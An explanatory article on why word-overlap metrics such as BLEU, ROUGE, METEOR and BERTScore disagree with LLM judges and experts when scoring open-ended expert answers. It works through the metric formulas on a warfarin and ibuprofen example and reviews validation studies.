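# Why BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR disagree with LLM judges on open-ended expert questions

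## Expert questions, reference answers and two kinds of score

A small language model with extra training in electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on questions in that field when BLEU scores the answers, but loses when another language model grades them. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) compared seven systems, including Claude and the small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. BLEU measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a prepared reference answer, and the small model scored 0.1195 to Claude's 0.0694. On ROUGE-1, a similar count of single words, it scored 0.4063 to Claude's 0.3661. The grading model, DeepSeek R1, marked answers to 417 questions as right or wrong. Claude finished first of the seven by this measure, and the small model tied for fifth.

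The obvious way to settle such a dispute is to ask specialists, but this takes a lot of time. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to choose the better of two long answers. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Anyone who wants to compare several models on hundreds of questions will therefore use an automatic score, in practice either an overlap metric such as BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade the answers.

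### Questions with many good answers

An open-ended expert question requires specialist knowledge and a free-text answer, which may run from a sentence to several paragraphs. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical questions for testing scoring methods, distinguishes open-ended questions by the form of their output, which is free text instead of a label such as "true" or one option out of four. Researchers also use the names open-response and long-form question answering for much the same task.

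One question in Xu and colleagues' expert evaluation was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. A language model answered that the follicles on top are more sensitive to a hormone and that the sides get less sun. A human answer from Reddit theorized that the growing skull and its muscles tighten a band of tissue across the scalp. The expert preferred the model's answer because it covered more than one cause, but noted that both missed genetics. Another answer built around genetics could be as good as either of these and share hardly a sentence with them.

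An open-ended question lets the writer choose the content, including which causes to mention, how much detail to give and which warnings to add. In translation, the source sentence determines what to convey, so two competent translators differ mostly in wording and word order. A short factual question leaves even less room for variation, because the answer either contains the right date or name or it doesn't.

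In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), word overlap followed human ratings better on factual questions than on open-ended ones. The study collected answers from seven models and compared human ratings with ROUGE-L, a metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. On WikiEval, a set of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, the overall correlation was 0.56 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). On ANTIQUE, which contains open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers users, it was -0.08. The ANTIQUE questions were not specialist ones, so the contrast concerns openness more than expertise. The two sets also differ in where their reference answers came from.

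### What a reference answer is

A score compares the model's answer, called the candidate answer, with a reference answer, which an expert usually writes. For the skin questions in *MORQA*, Yim and colleagues started with replies that doctors had posted in an online forum and added two more answers per question from board-certified dermatologists. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), at least two domain experts validated each reference answer.

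Experts increasingly check reference answers instead of writing them. Ahrens and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B generate questions and answers from the cardiology literature, and a human expert corrected a subset. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used a language model to draft questions and answers about hospital patients' records. Physicians reviewed 675 of these pairs and kept 508.

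Even a careful reference includes only some of what a good answer could contain. Cahoon and colleagues broke models' answers into separate facts and looked for each fact in the reference. Across nine models and five ways of giving them the patient's record, the average share of facts with a match ranged from 0.17 to 0.63. The unmatched facts were mostly faithful to the record too, since in a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of all the facts in the models' answers were. Some of the unmatched facts were surely padding, and comparison with the reference cannot separate padding from useful additions. But when the same researchers generated several references per question to represent different clinical readings of it, they found that scoring against a single reference systematically underestimates the models. Aledhari and colleagues similarly warn that distance from the reference on their own measure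 does not necessarily mean low quality.

References can also be wrong. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, an emergency physician audited answers to 120 questions and rated the reference fully correct in only 44% of the audit records and outright wrong in 29.5%. Faulty references also caused correct answers to lose marks, accounting for 63% of the cases in which the automatic scoring had wrongly failed an answer. The audit had a single reviewer and covered one version of one dataset, so it is weak evidence about how often references are wrong in general.

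### Two families of score

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are overlap metrics. They count the words or n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a candidate answer shares with the reference and turn the count into a score, normally between 0 and 1. METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with a common stem. The calculation takes little compute, and anyone who repeats it with the same settings gets the same result. Researchers designed BLEU and METEOR for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, not for testing expert answers. Using them for question answering assumes that greater similarity to the reference indicates better quality, an assumption that Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) spell out in their review of such scores, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore also measure similarity to the reference, but they match numerical representations of words, so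 a paraphrase can count as close.

An LLM judge reads a question and either marks one candidate answer or chooses between two. In reference-guided judging, the prompt also contains a reference answer; in reference-free judging, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The prompt may also include a rubric, a written list of criteria. Ahrens and colleagues gave their judge the passage from which each question came, to keep it from inventing grounds for its verdict. A judge can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, which an overlap metric cannot do. But nobody can say with confidence whether a judge's mark reflects an answer's medical content or its style, whereas a low BLEU score can be traced to particular missing n-grams.

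### Domain-tuned and general models

The opening example compares a domain-tuned model with a general one. A general model such as Claude has learned from many kinds of text and handles a wide range of tasks. A domain-tuned model starts out the same way, but its developers then train it further on material from one field, often written as questions and answers.

Ahrens and colleagues followed a typical procedure. They converted documents on electrocardiography to plain text, removed author details and reference lists, split the files by chapter, and prompted Llama 3.3 70B to write question and answer pairs from each part. They used four fifths of the pairs for training and divided the rest between validation and testing. The model being trained predicts the answer to each question piece by piece, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers, called parameters. Only errors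 in the answer count, so the model learns to produce answers like those in the set but does not learn to write questions. To save memory, the researchers used QLoRA, which restricted the adjustments to 3.7% of the parameters. They stopped after two passes through the data, when performance on the validation pairs had begun to worsen.

The test pairs came from the same generator and documents as the training pairs, so the tuned model had practice in both the subject and the phrasing of the reference answers, whereas Claude had no practice in the phrasing. The pattern is not limited to cardiology. *When Metrics Disagree* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for a clinical version of Llama 2, although the judge's preference for the untuned model in that study was well within the range expected by chance.

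### How to measure agreement with experts

Researchers compare each score with expert judgments to find out which to trust, and they can express the result in several ways. Suppose an expert ranks four answers to one question P, Q, R, S, from best to worst, and a score ranks them Q, P, R, S. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and reverse one, P and Q.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the score picks the answer that the expert preferred, here 5/6 or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Rank correlation runs from -1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by the total, which gives (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the difference between each item's two ranks and gives 0.8. The same performance can therefore be reported as 0.67, 0.8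 or 0.83, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same measure.

Yim and colleagues test whether a score reproduces the expert's win, loss or tie. With three possible outcomes, 0.5 is no longer the accuracy expected from guessing. Studies also differ in what they pair. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) calculates pairwise accuracy over pairs of whole translation systems, not pairs of single texts.

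Answer-level agreement means that a score ranks single answers as experts do. Model-level agreement means only that it ranks the averages of whole models as experts do, which is possible even if it ranks single answers poorly. Suppose experts prefer model X's answer to model Y's on each of 100 questions, and a score ranks X's answer higher with a probability of 0.6 each time, independently. The score is wrong on about 40 questions, but it still ranks X higher on a majority of the 100 with a probability of about 97%, because the errors are usually too few to outweigh the correct rankings.

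BLEU has long behaved this way in machine translation, the task it was designed for. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments exceeded 0.9 for whole systems but stayed below 0.5 for single segments of text. Oliva and colleagues report that the original validations of BLEU and ROUGE looked only at whole systems.

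LLM judges can show the same gap. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for one of two anonymous answers. They measured agreement with the voters on single comparisons using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30, yet its ranking of the nine models had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the voters' ranking, meaning that 34 of 36 model pairs were in the same order. Averaging over many comparisons did not bring every judge's ranking close to the voters'. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 21 of 36 pairs, where guessing would get 18. The voters were ordinary users, so these results show how the two measures can differ but don't measure agreement with experts.

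A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose experts prefer model X on 55 of 100 questions and model Y on 45, and a judge agrees with them on 90. If all ten of its errors favour Y, the judge ranks Y first by 55 to 45. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread over the models, as well as how many there are. Among the 48 judges it compared, those that did better on single answers were not always better at ranking models. A judge's errors could easily all go in one direction when a domain-tuned model phrases things as the references do.

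### Likeness, approval and preference

An overlap metric measures how closely an answer resembles a reference, an LLM judge's score measures that judge's approval, and an expert's choice expresses that expert's preference. Any two of these can agree while the third differs. In the electrocardiography study, the overlap metrics differed from the other two. A cardiologist who assessed answers to 50 additional questions placed Claude in the top group and the tuned 8B model in the bottom group, much as the LLM judge had.

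Yim and colleagues found a different split. They had three expert answers to each question about wounds. They scored one of the three against the other two, and scored GPT-4o's answers against all three.

| English wound-care questions | Expert answer, held out | GPT-4o answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 |

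Here GPT-4o scored higher than the held-out answers on the overlap metrics and with the judge, but lower with the human experts. The comparison is not quite fair to the held-out answers, because GPT-4o had an extra reference to match and was grading its own work, which may well have helped it. The extra reference might explain its small leads on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Neither problem affects the experts' scores, however, and the judge and the experts disagreed more on the Chinese version of the questions. There the judge gave GPT-4o 0.78 and the held-out answers 0.66, while the experts gave GPT-4o 0.66 and the held-out answers 0.975.

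## How BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR compute a score

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all search the candidate answer for words from the reference answer. They differ in what they divide the matches by, how they reward word order, and whether a synonym counts. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks about painkillers, and the expert's reference answer is "avoid ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin". Three models reply:

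- The wrong answer: "take ibuprofen because it lowers the risk of bleeding with warfarin"
- The close paraphrase: "avoid ibuprofen since it raises your risk of bleeding on warfarin"
- The free answer: "people taking blood thinners should usually choose paracetamol since NSAIDs can cause haemorrhage"

The last two answers are right. The close paraphrase replaces only "because", "the" and "with". Ibuprofen is an NSAID and warfarin is a blood thinner, so the free answer gives much the same advice in more general terms, but it shares no words with the reference.

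### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive, according to *TensorBLEU* (2025). The score is based mainly on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU normally calculates precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. Nine of the wrong answer's 11 words are in the reference, as are seven of its ten two-word runs, five of its nine three-word runs and three of its eight four-word runs.

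Repeating a word that is likely to appear in the reference could inflate a candidate's precision. BLEU prevents this by clipping the count, so that an n-gram matches at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "bleeding" once, the candidate "bleeding bleeding bleeding" gets one match out of three.

The full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions, and the fourth root of their product is their geometric mean. BP is the brevity penalty, which is 1 for now. The wrong answer scores (9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9 × 3/8)^(1/4), or 0.59. Translation researchers usually multiply by 100 and would report this as a BLEU of 59.

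BLEU includes a brevity penalty (BP) because precision doesn't measure what a candidate leaves out. A candidate that copied only "avoid ibuprofen because it" from the reference would have a precision of 1 for all four n-gram lengths. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 - r/c) when the candidate is shorter. For the four-word copy, BP is e^(1 - 11/4), which reduces the score from 1 to 0.17. BLEU has no similar penalty for long candidates, but extra words not in the reference lower the precisions.

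BLEU multiplies the precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The close paraphrase shares eight of its 11 words with the reference, four of its ten bigrams and one of its nine three-word runs ("risk of bleeding"). None of its four-word runs match, because each contains at least one of the three replaced words. Its BLEU is therefore 0, the same as the free answer's. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) gave this problem as one of their reasons for designing METEOR, and wrote that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless.

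BLEU was designed to score a whole test set rather than single sentences. It divides the total number of matches across the test set by the total number of n-grams in the candidates. Over hundreds of sentences some four-word runs nearly always match, so the four-word precision is rarely zero. For a test set containing only the wrong answer and the close paraphrase, pooling the counts gives precisions of 17/22, 11/20, 6/18 and 3/16 and a BLEU of 0.40. Averaging their separate scores of 0.59 and 0 gives 0.29, which a paper could also report as the model's BLEU.

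Researchers score single texts with smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small number. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a smoothed variant proposed for this purpose. Of the several smoothing methods, exponential smoothing counts the first n-gram length without a match as half a match and the next as a quarter, which gives the close paraphrase 0.21. Another method adds one to the numerator and denominator of every fraction except the first, which gives 0.29. Under either method, the close paraphrase still gets at most half the wrong answer's score.

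Papineni and colleagues validated BLEU on translations of Chinese news into English by three machine systems and two human translators. The scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. These figures are less impressive than they look because each is based on only five points, and the human translations probably differed enough from the machine translations for even a crude measure to distinguish them. Three years later, Banerjee and Lavie found a correlation of 0.82 for BLEU on seven Chinese-to-English systems.

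### ROUGE

Precision suits translation because a translation should add nothing to the source. A summary has to leave things out, so a metric for summaries should check whether they keep the important points. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) therefore introduced a set of metrics based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate reproduces. Automatic metrics would also save time. According to Lin, even simple manual scoring of the summaries at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a regular comparison of summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours.

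ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. A candidate that only said "avoid ibuprofen" would have a ROUGE-1 precision of 1, because both words are in the reference, and a recall of 2/11, or 0.18. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Papers on question answering now often report F1 instead, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score for "avoid ibuprofen" is 0.31. The choice between recall and F1 matters more when candidates vary in length, because adding words to a candidate can raise its recall but never lower it. This did little harm at DUC, where each task had a target length, but it would favor long answers in a test where models write as much as they like. Sun and colleagues used F1 for the clinical answers on which their word-overlap scores and LLM judge disagreed.

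The wrong answer is the same length as the reference, so its recall, precision and F1 are equal. It scores 9/11 (0.82) on ROUGE-1 and 7/10 (0.70) on ROUGE-2, while the close paraphrase scores 0.73 and 0.40.

ROUGE-L rewards word order without requiring the words to be adjacent. It measures the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. The longest common subsequence is three words for the first ("police the gunman") and two for the second, so ROUGE-L gives 0.75 and 0.5. Lin also points out that "the gunman police killed" gets only 0.5, because ROUGE-L can count either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

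In the ibuprofen example, the wrong answer shares nine words with the reference, all in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 9/11, the same as its ROUGE-1. The close paraphrase again gets 8/11. Both metrics score the wrong answer higher, and neither reflects that it could put a patient in hospital.

For texts of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence separately and counts the reference words that appear in at least one of the common subsequences. If a five-word reference sentence shares its first and second words with one candidate sentence, and its first, third and fifth words with another, the count is four. A program that treats the whole candidate as a single string would also count four if the sentences came in that order, but only three if they came in reverse. Two programs can therefore report different ROUGE-L scores for the same answer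 of several paragraphs.

Lin validated the ROUGE metrics on DUC results from 2001 to 2003. Human judges had compared each system's summary with one human-written summary and estimated how much of its content the system had covered. Lin calculated the Pearson correlation (1 when the points lie on a rising straight line) between the systems' average coverage and their average ROUGE scores. For 100-word summaries of single documents, the correlation was 0.84 for ROUGE-2 and 0.83 for ROUGE-L over the 12 systems of 2001, and 0.99 for both over the 14 systems of 2002. For 100-word summaries of several documents, the correlation for ROUGE-L was lower, at 0.49 to 0.65, depending on the year and the number of references.

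The human judges were also measuring how closely a summary matched a reference. Lin's results therefore show that ROUGE can often replace a person who compares the content of two texts, but not that it can replace an expert who checks whether a text is right. A good point missing from the human-written reference would not have raised a summary's score from the judges or from ROUGE.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to address several weaknesses of BLEU in evaluating machine translation. METEOR gives recall more weight than precision, counts some non-identical words as matches, and measures word order directly instead of through longer n-grams. It also avoids multiplying n-gram precisions together, which makes a BLEU score zero when any one of them is zero.

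METEOR first aligns the two texts, pairing each candidate word with at most one reference word. It does this in three stages, each of which considers only the words left unpaired by earlier stages. The first stage pairs identical words. The second pairs words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", using the Porter stemmer, a program that strips endings by rule. The third pairs synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meaning. When several pairings within a stage match the same number of words, METEOR prefers the one with the fewest crossings between the lines that would join matched words if the texts were written one above the other.

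Two words count as synonyms if any sense of one shares a WordNet group with any sense of the other. Banerjee and Lavie call this a poor man's method because it does not work out which sense the writer meant, so "discharge" from a hospital could match "fire". It also does not match a category with its members. "NSAIDs" does not match "ibuprofen", and "blood thinners" does not match "warfarin", though a doctor would read either pair as referring to the same risk.

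From the alignment METEOR calculates precision P and recall R over single words and combines them in a mean that leans heavily towards recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

The two-word answer "avoid ibuprofen", with its perfect precision and low recall, gets 0.20 by this formula, against 0.31 for the ordinary F1. METEOR then groups the matched words into chunks, stretches that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and applies a penalty for fragmentation:

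Penalty = 0.5 × (number of chunks / number of matched words)³

METEOR = F × (1 - Penalty)

In Banerjee and Lavie's example for METEOR, the translation is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". The missing "then" splits the six matched words into two chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.02. If no two matched words are neighbours in both texts, every matched word is its own chunk and the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5.

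The wrong ibuprofen answer has nine matched words in two chunks, "ibuprofen because it" and "the risk of bleeding with warfarin". Its F is 0.82 and its penalty is 0.005, so its METEOR score is 0.81. The close paraphrase has eight matches in four chunks, which gives a penalty of 0.06 and a score of 0.68. In the free answer, the synonym stage can match "haemorrhage" with "bleeding", which gives a precision of 1/13, a recall of 1/11 and an F of 0.09. Because this is the only match, it forms one chunk and gets the maximum penalty of 0.5, which halves the score to 0.04.

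| Score against the single reference | Wrong answer | Close paraphrase | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, without smoothing | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0 |
| METEOR, 2005 formula | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

All five scores rank the dangerous answer first. It differs from the reference in two words, while the close paraphrase differs in three, and the metrics don't account for the fact that "take" and "lowers" reverse the advice while "since", "your" and "on" leave it unchanged. The example is artificial, and most wrong answers don't copy nine of 11 words from the reference. Longer answers bring other problems, which have more to do with how many ways there are to write them.

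Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR more demandingly than BLEU or ROUGE had been tested, because they compared its scores with human ratings for single sentences as well as whole systems. They used 664 Arabic and 920 Chinese sentences, each with four reference translations. Six systems had translated the Arabic and seven the Chinese, and two people had rated every translation from one to five for adequacy and fluency. Across the seven Chinese systems, METEOR's correlation with the human ratings was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for BLEU. Recall alone reached 0.94 and precision 0.75, so most of the improvement came from measuring how much of the reference the translation covered.

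METEOR's correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.35 for Arabic and 0.33 for Chinese. Stemming and synonyms together added about 0.04 to the correlation from exact matching, and the fragmentation penalty added less than 0.01. The correlations were low partly because two raters often disagreed about a sentence. When Banerjee and Lavie used ratings that another group had adjusted for such differences, the correlations rose to 0.40 and 0.37. These are still weak for a metric designed to score single sentences, especially in translation, where the references leave far less freedom than an open-ended question does.

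### Settings that change the scores

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) objects to treating BLEU as a single metric. BLEU is a family of calculations with adjustable settings, and papers often don't report which settings they used. The same is true of ROUGE and METEOR.

Before a program can count words, it has to split the text into words. This step, tokenisation, involves choices about punctuation, hyphens and capital letters. If the wrong ibuprofen answer ended in a full stop, and the program treated "warfarin." as a different word from "warfarin", the answer's BLEU would drop from 0.59 to 0.47. Post scored one translation system's output using several common ways of preparing the text. German-to-English scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0 on the 100-point scale, and the spread averaged about one point across 12 language directions. Ignoring capital letters usually changed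 the score by about another point. Many papers at the time reported improvements smaller than these differences.

Tokenisation can change the score much more when the text is unusual. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores one sequence of glosses, which are written labels for signs, against another. The BLEU score is 25.61 with a standard tokeniser and 10.18 without it, because the tokeniser splits asterisks off the labels and the asterisks then match each other. Even the lower score is above zero only because of smoothing, since the two sequences share no run of three labels. Clinical text contains many doses, units, abbreviations and hyphenated drug names that a tokeniser could also split, but the size of the effect there can't be estimated from the gloss example.

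Stemming treats "killed" and "kill" as the same word, so it would raise the ROUGE-L score of "police kill the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. In Lin's tests, stemming hardly affected ROUGE's correlation with human scores for 100-word summaries of single documents. Removing function words such as "the" and "of" had a much larger effect in some tasks. It raised ROUGE-1's correlation with human scores from 0.48 to 0.86 for the 100-word multi-document summaries from 2001, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.49 for the ten-word multi-document summaries from 2002. The drop may be partly noise because Lin had only six systems in the 2002 comparison, but no setting was best for every task.

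The order of the first two ibuprofen answers depends on function words. Without "because", "since", "it", "the", "your", "of", "with" and "on", the close paraphrase is identical to the reference and its ROUGE-1 rises to 1, while the wrong answer falls to 0.67. The original METEOR paper is ambiguous about whether function words are matched. Banerjee and Lavie mention that the exact stage does not match them, but the figures in the table assume that the stem stage does, since identical words have identical stems. If a program never matched them, the close paraphrase would get 0.39 and the wrong answer 0.18. The free answer stays at or near the bottom whether or not function words are counted.

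A second reference helps more with that kind of answer. Suppose another expert had written "patients on blood thinners should choose paracetamol because NSAIDs can cause bleeding". METEOR scores the candidate against each reference and keeps the better result, so the free answer would rise from 0.04 to 0.73. A program that keeps the best ROUGE-L score would report 0.64, the score against the new reference, but Lin's own package would report 0.32. It leaves out each reference in turn and averages the results, so that human and machine summaries are scored against the same number of references. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in any reference, but the free answer shares no four-word run with either one, so its score stays at 0 without smoothing.

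Extra references have a similar effect on real translations. Post reports that the same output from one English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. BLEU scores from a test with three expert answers per question are therefore not comparable with scores from a test with one answer per question, even if the questions are equally hard.

METEOR also exists in several versions, and a score reported only as "METEOR" may come from any of them. Version 1.3 (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) made paraphrase matching more precise and distinguished content words from function words. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which used METEOR to score descriptions of images, gives a formula with three adjustable parameters, and the 2005 formula is one setting of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the 2005 formula, and Sun and colleagues print it without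 the fragmentation penalty. Dropping the penalty would barely change the wrong answer's score but would raise the free answer's from 0.04 to 0.09.

Post's remedy for BLEU was sacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenisation and prints its settings in a short line. *TensorBLEU* describes it as the standard for published results. Researchers outside translation don't have to use it, so a BLEU of 0.12 in a medical paper may be calculated differently from a BLEU of 0.12 in a legal one. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same settings apply to every model, but a setting can still favour one way of writing over another, as the function words show.

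These details can determine which model a developer picks. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) defines the best model for a task as the one with the highest average score against the reference answers. Depending on the task, that score is BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, or a check for an exact or mathematically equivalent answer.

### BERTScore

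BERTScore, the best-known embedding metric, also computes precision and recall, but it measures how similar words are instead of counting matches. A language model such as BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares every word of the candidate with every word of the reference by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Recall is the average, over the reference words, of each word's similarity to its closest counterpart in the candidate. Precision is the same average over the candidate words, and F1 combines the two. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", though the second is closer in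 meaning. BERTScore's softer matching should help to avoid this mistake. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so the paper offers a rescaled version in which a pair of unrelated sentences scores about 0 and the ranking stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on machine translation and image captions, where it generally followed human judgments better than BLEU did. The free ibuprofen answer would surely do better here than on BLEU, but the wrong answer would probably still score very high, because nine of its 11 words are the same as in the reference and "raises" and "lowers" occur in such similar sentences that their embeddings are likely to be close.

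## Why shared wording says little about a long answer

The ibuprofen answers were single sentences that shared either most of their words with the reference or none. Answers of several paragraphs usually fall in between. They share some words with almost any text in the same language, but their writers can choose different facts, wording and length. Each of these choices can change a BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR score more than a serious mistake does.

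### Many valid answers

Competent writers can summarise the same document in very different words, so a low overlap score doesn't show that a summary is bad. *References Matter* (2025) measured this overlap in three collections of documents that several people had summarised, scoring each summary against the others for the same document. The average ROUGE-L scores for the three collections were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100.

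The scores also depended heavily on the writer. One collection has 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each. The best and worst ROUGE-1 scores among an article's human summaries were about 35 points apart on average, while the outputs of all the tested models were less than 20 points apart. The study then drew one reference per article at random, ranked 20 summarisation systems against these references, and repeated this 100 times. The BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed weakly or moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. METEOR rankings were more stable. A test with one expert answer per question could therefore produce a different winner if a different expert had written the answers.

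People answering an open question choose their facts as well as their wording, whereas people summarising the same article start from the same facts. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), Krishnappa, Das and colleagues put Reddit questions to four models. One question was "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?" The reference, a summary of the Reddit replies, mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and the Bermuda Triangle. One model chose Amelia Earhart's disappearance, an equally good answer, and got 0.27 out of 100 on BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts only single words. Few expert questions are this open, but a doctor explaining a symptom also has to decide which causes to mention.

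### Paraphrase and extra detail

A word-overlap score drops when an answer states the same fact as the reference in different words, or adds a correct detail that the reference leaves out. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) studied a French-language system that reads a description of a plant and answers a question about it. A biodiversity expert rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities. One question asked for the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets, and the reference answer was "The hairs are white." The system replied that the underside had fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs. The expert gave this answer 5 for both accuracy and completeness, but it scored 1.7 out of 100 on BLEU and 22.2 on ROUGE-L.

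Another question asked which organs the description mentioned. The system left out the peduncle, the stalk that carries the flowers, so the expert lowered its completeness rating to 4. Its answer still scored 50.6 on BLEU, about 30 times the score of the complete answer about the hairs. In a third case, the low score came from the reference, which described both the base and the tip of the leaves although the question concerned only the base. The system described the base correctly, and the expert gave it 5 for both accuracy and completeness, but it scored only 8.2 on BLEU.

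Nainia and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate mismatches, so we can't tell from them how common mismatches are. On average the answers did well on every measure, with a BLEU of 51.5, a ROUGE-L of 77.1 and an accuracy rating of 4.74. Only one expert rated the answers, and another might have rated them differently. The answers were also short and came almost directly from the description, which should suit an overlap metric. A long answer in the writer's own words can differ harmlessly from the reference in many more places.

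### Words that match by chance

The sentence "the cost of the house rose because it came with a garden" is useless to a patient who takes warfarin, but it gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.43 because it shares "the", "of", "because", "it" and "with" with the reference about ibuprofen. The free answer correctly recommended paracetamol and scored 0.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a score comes from such matches. They sampled 15,000 questions from AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open-ended questions, and had five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each one in under 50 words. They kept the 11,528 questions that no model declined to answer. They scored each answer against all the direct replies to its question on Reddit and kept the best match. Then they shuffled each model's answers, so that every question was paired with an answer to a different question,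 and scored them again.

Real answers averaged 21.9 on BLEU-1 and shuffled ones 16.6, so an answer to the wrong question got about three quarters of the score. Averaging over the replies instead of keeping the best match lowered the scores to 7.0 and 5.2, but the ratio hardly changed. On ROUGE-L, the real answers scored 19.0 and the shuffled ones 12.3. Chance matches are rarer with bigrams, and the ROUGE-2 scores were 6.2 and 1.5. But counting longer runs of words also makes the score more sensitive to paraphrase.

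Embedding metrics have the same problem. Shuffled answers got a raw BERTScore F1 of 84.3, while real ones scored 85.3 to 86.6, depending on the model. A BERTScore of 86 therefore means little unless the reader knows what an unrelated answer would score.

The group's earlier Reddit study lacked such a baseline. Krishnappa and colleagues found that all four models had a cosine similarity above 99% with the reference but a BLEU-1 below 8, and concluded that the models preserved the meaning while changing the words. This is doubtful, because the answer about Amelia Earhart had a similarity of 99.5% with a reference that didn't mention her. In *RECOM*, which used embeddings designed for comparing sentences, real answers had a similarity of about 29% with the replies and shuffled ones about 5%. The earlier study's 99% probably came mostly from its choice of embeddings.

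### Errors that turn on one word

The wrong ibuprofen answer outscored the right ones because it changed so few words, and researchers have found the same problem in real medical texts. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) altered spinal MRI reports in several controlled ways and measured how far their scores fell. Paraphrasing a report lowered its BLEU score by 14.2%. Reversing a negation lowered it by only 6.6%, and naming the wrong part of the spine by 5.3%, though either change could mislead a surgeon.

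*ReEvalMed* (2025) found much the same in medical reports, where BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores often fell after changes of style that made no clinical difference. BLEU reflected serious errors somewhat better than the other two, especially omissions. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o made every sentence of the reference summaries false by replacing a few words, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell.

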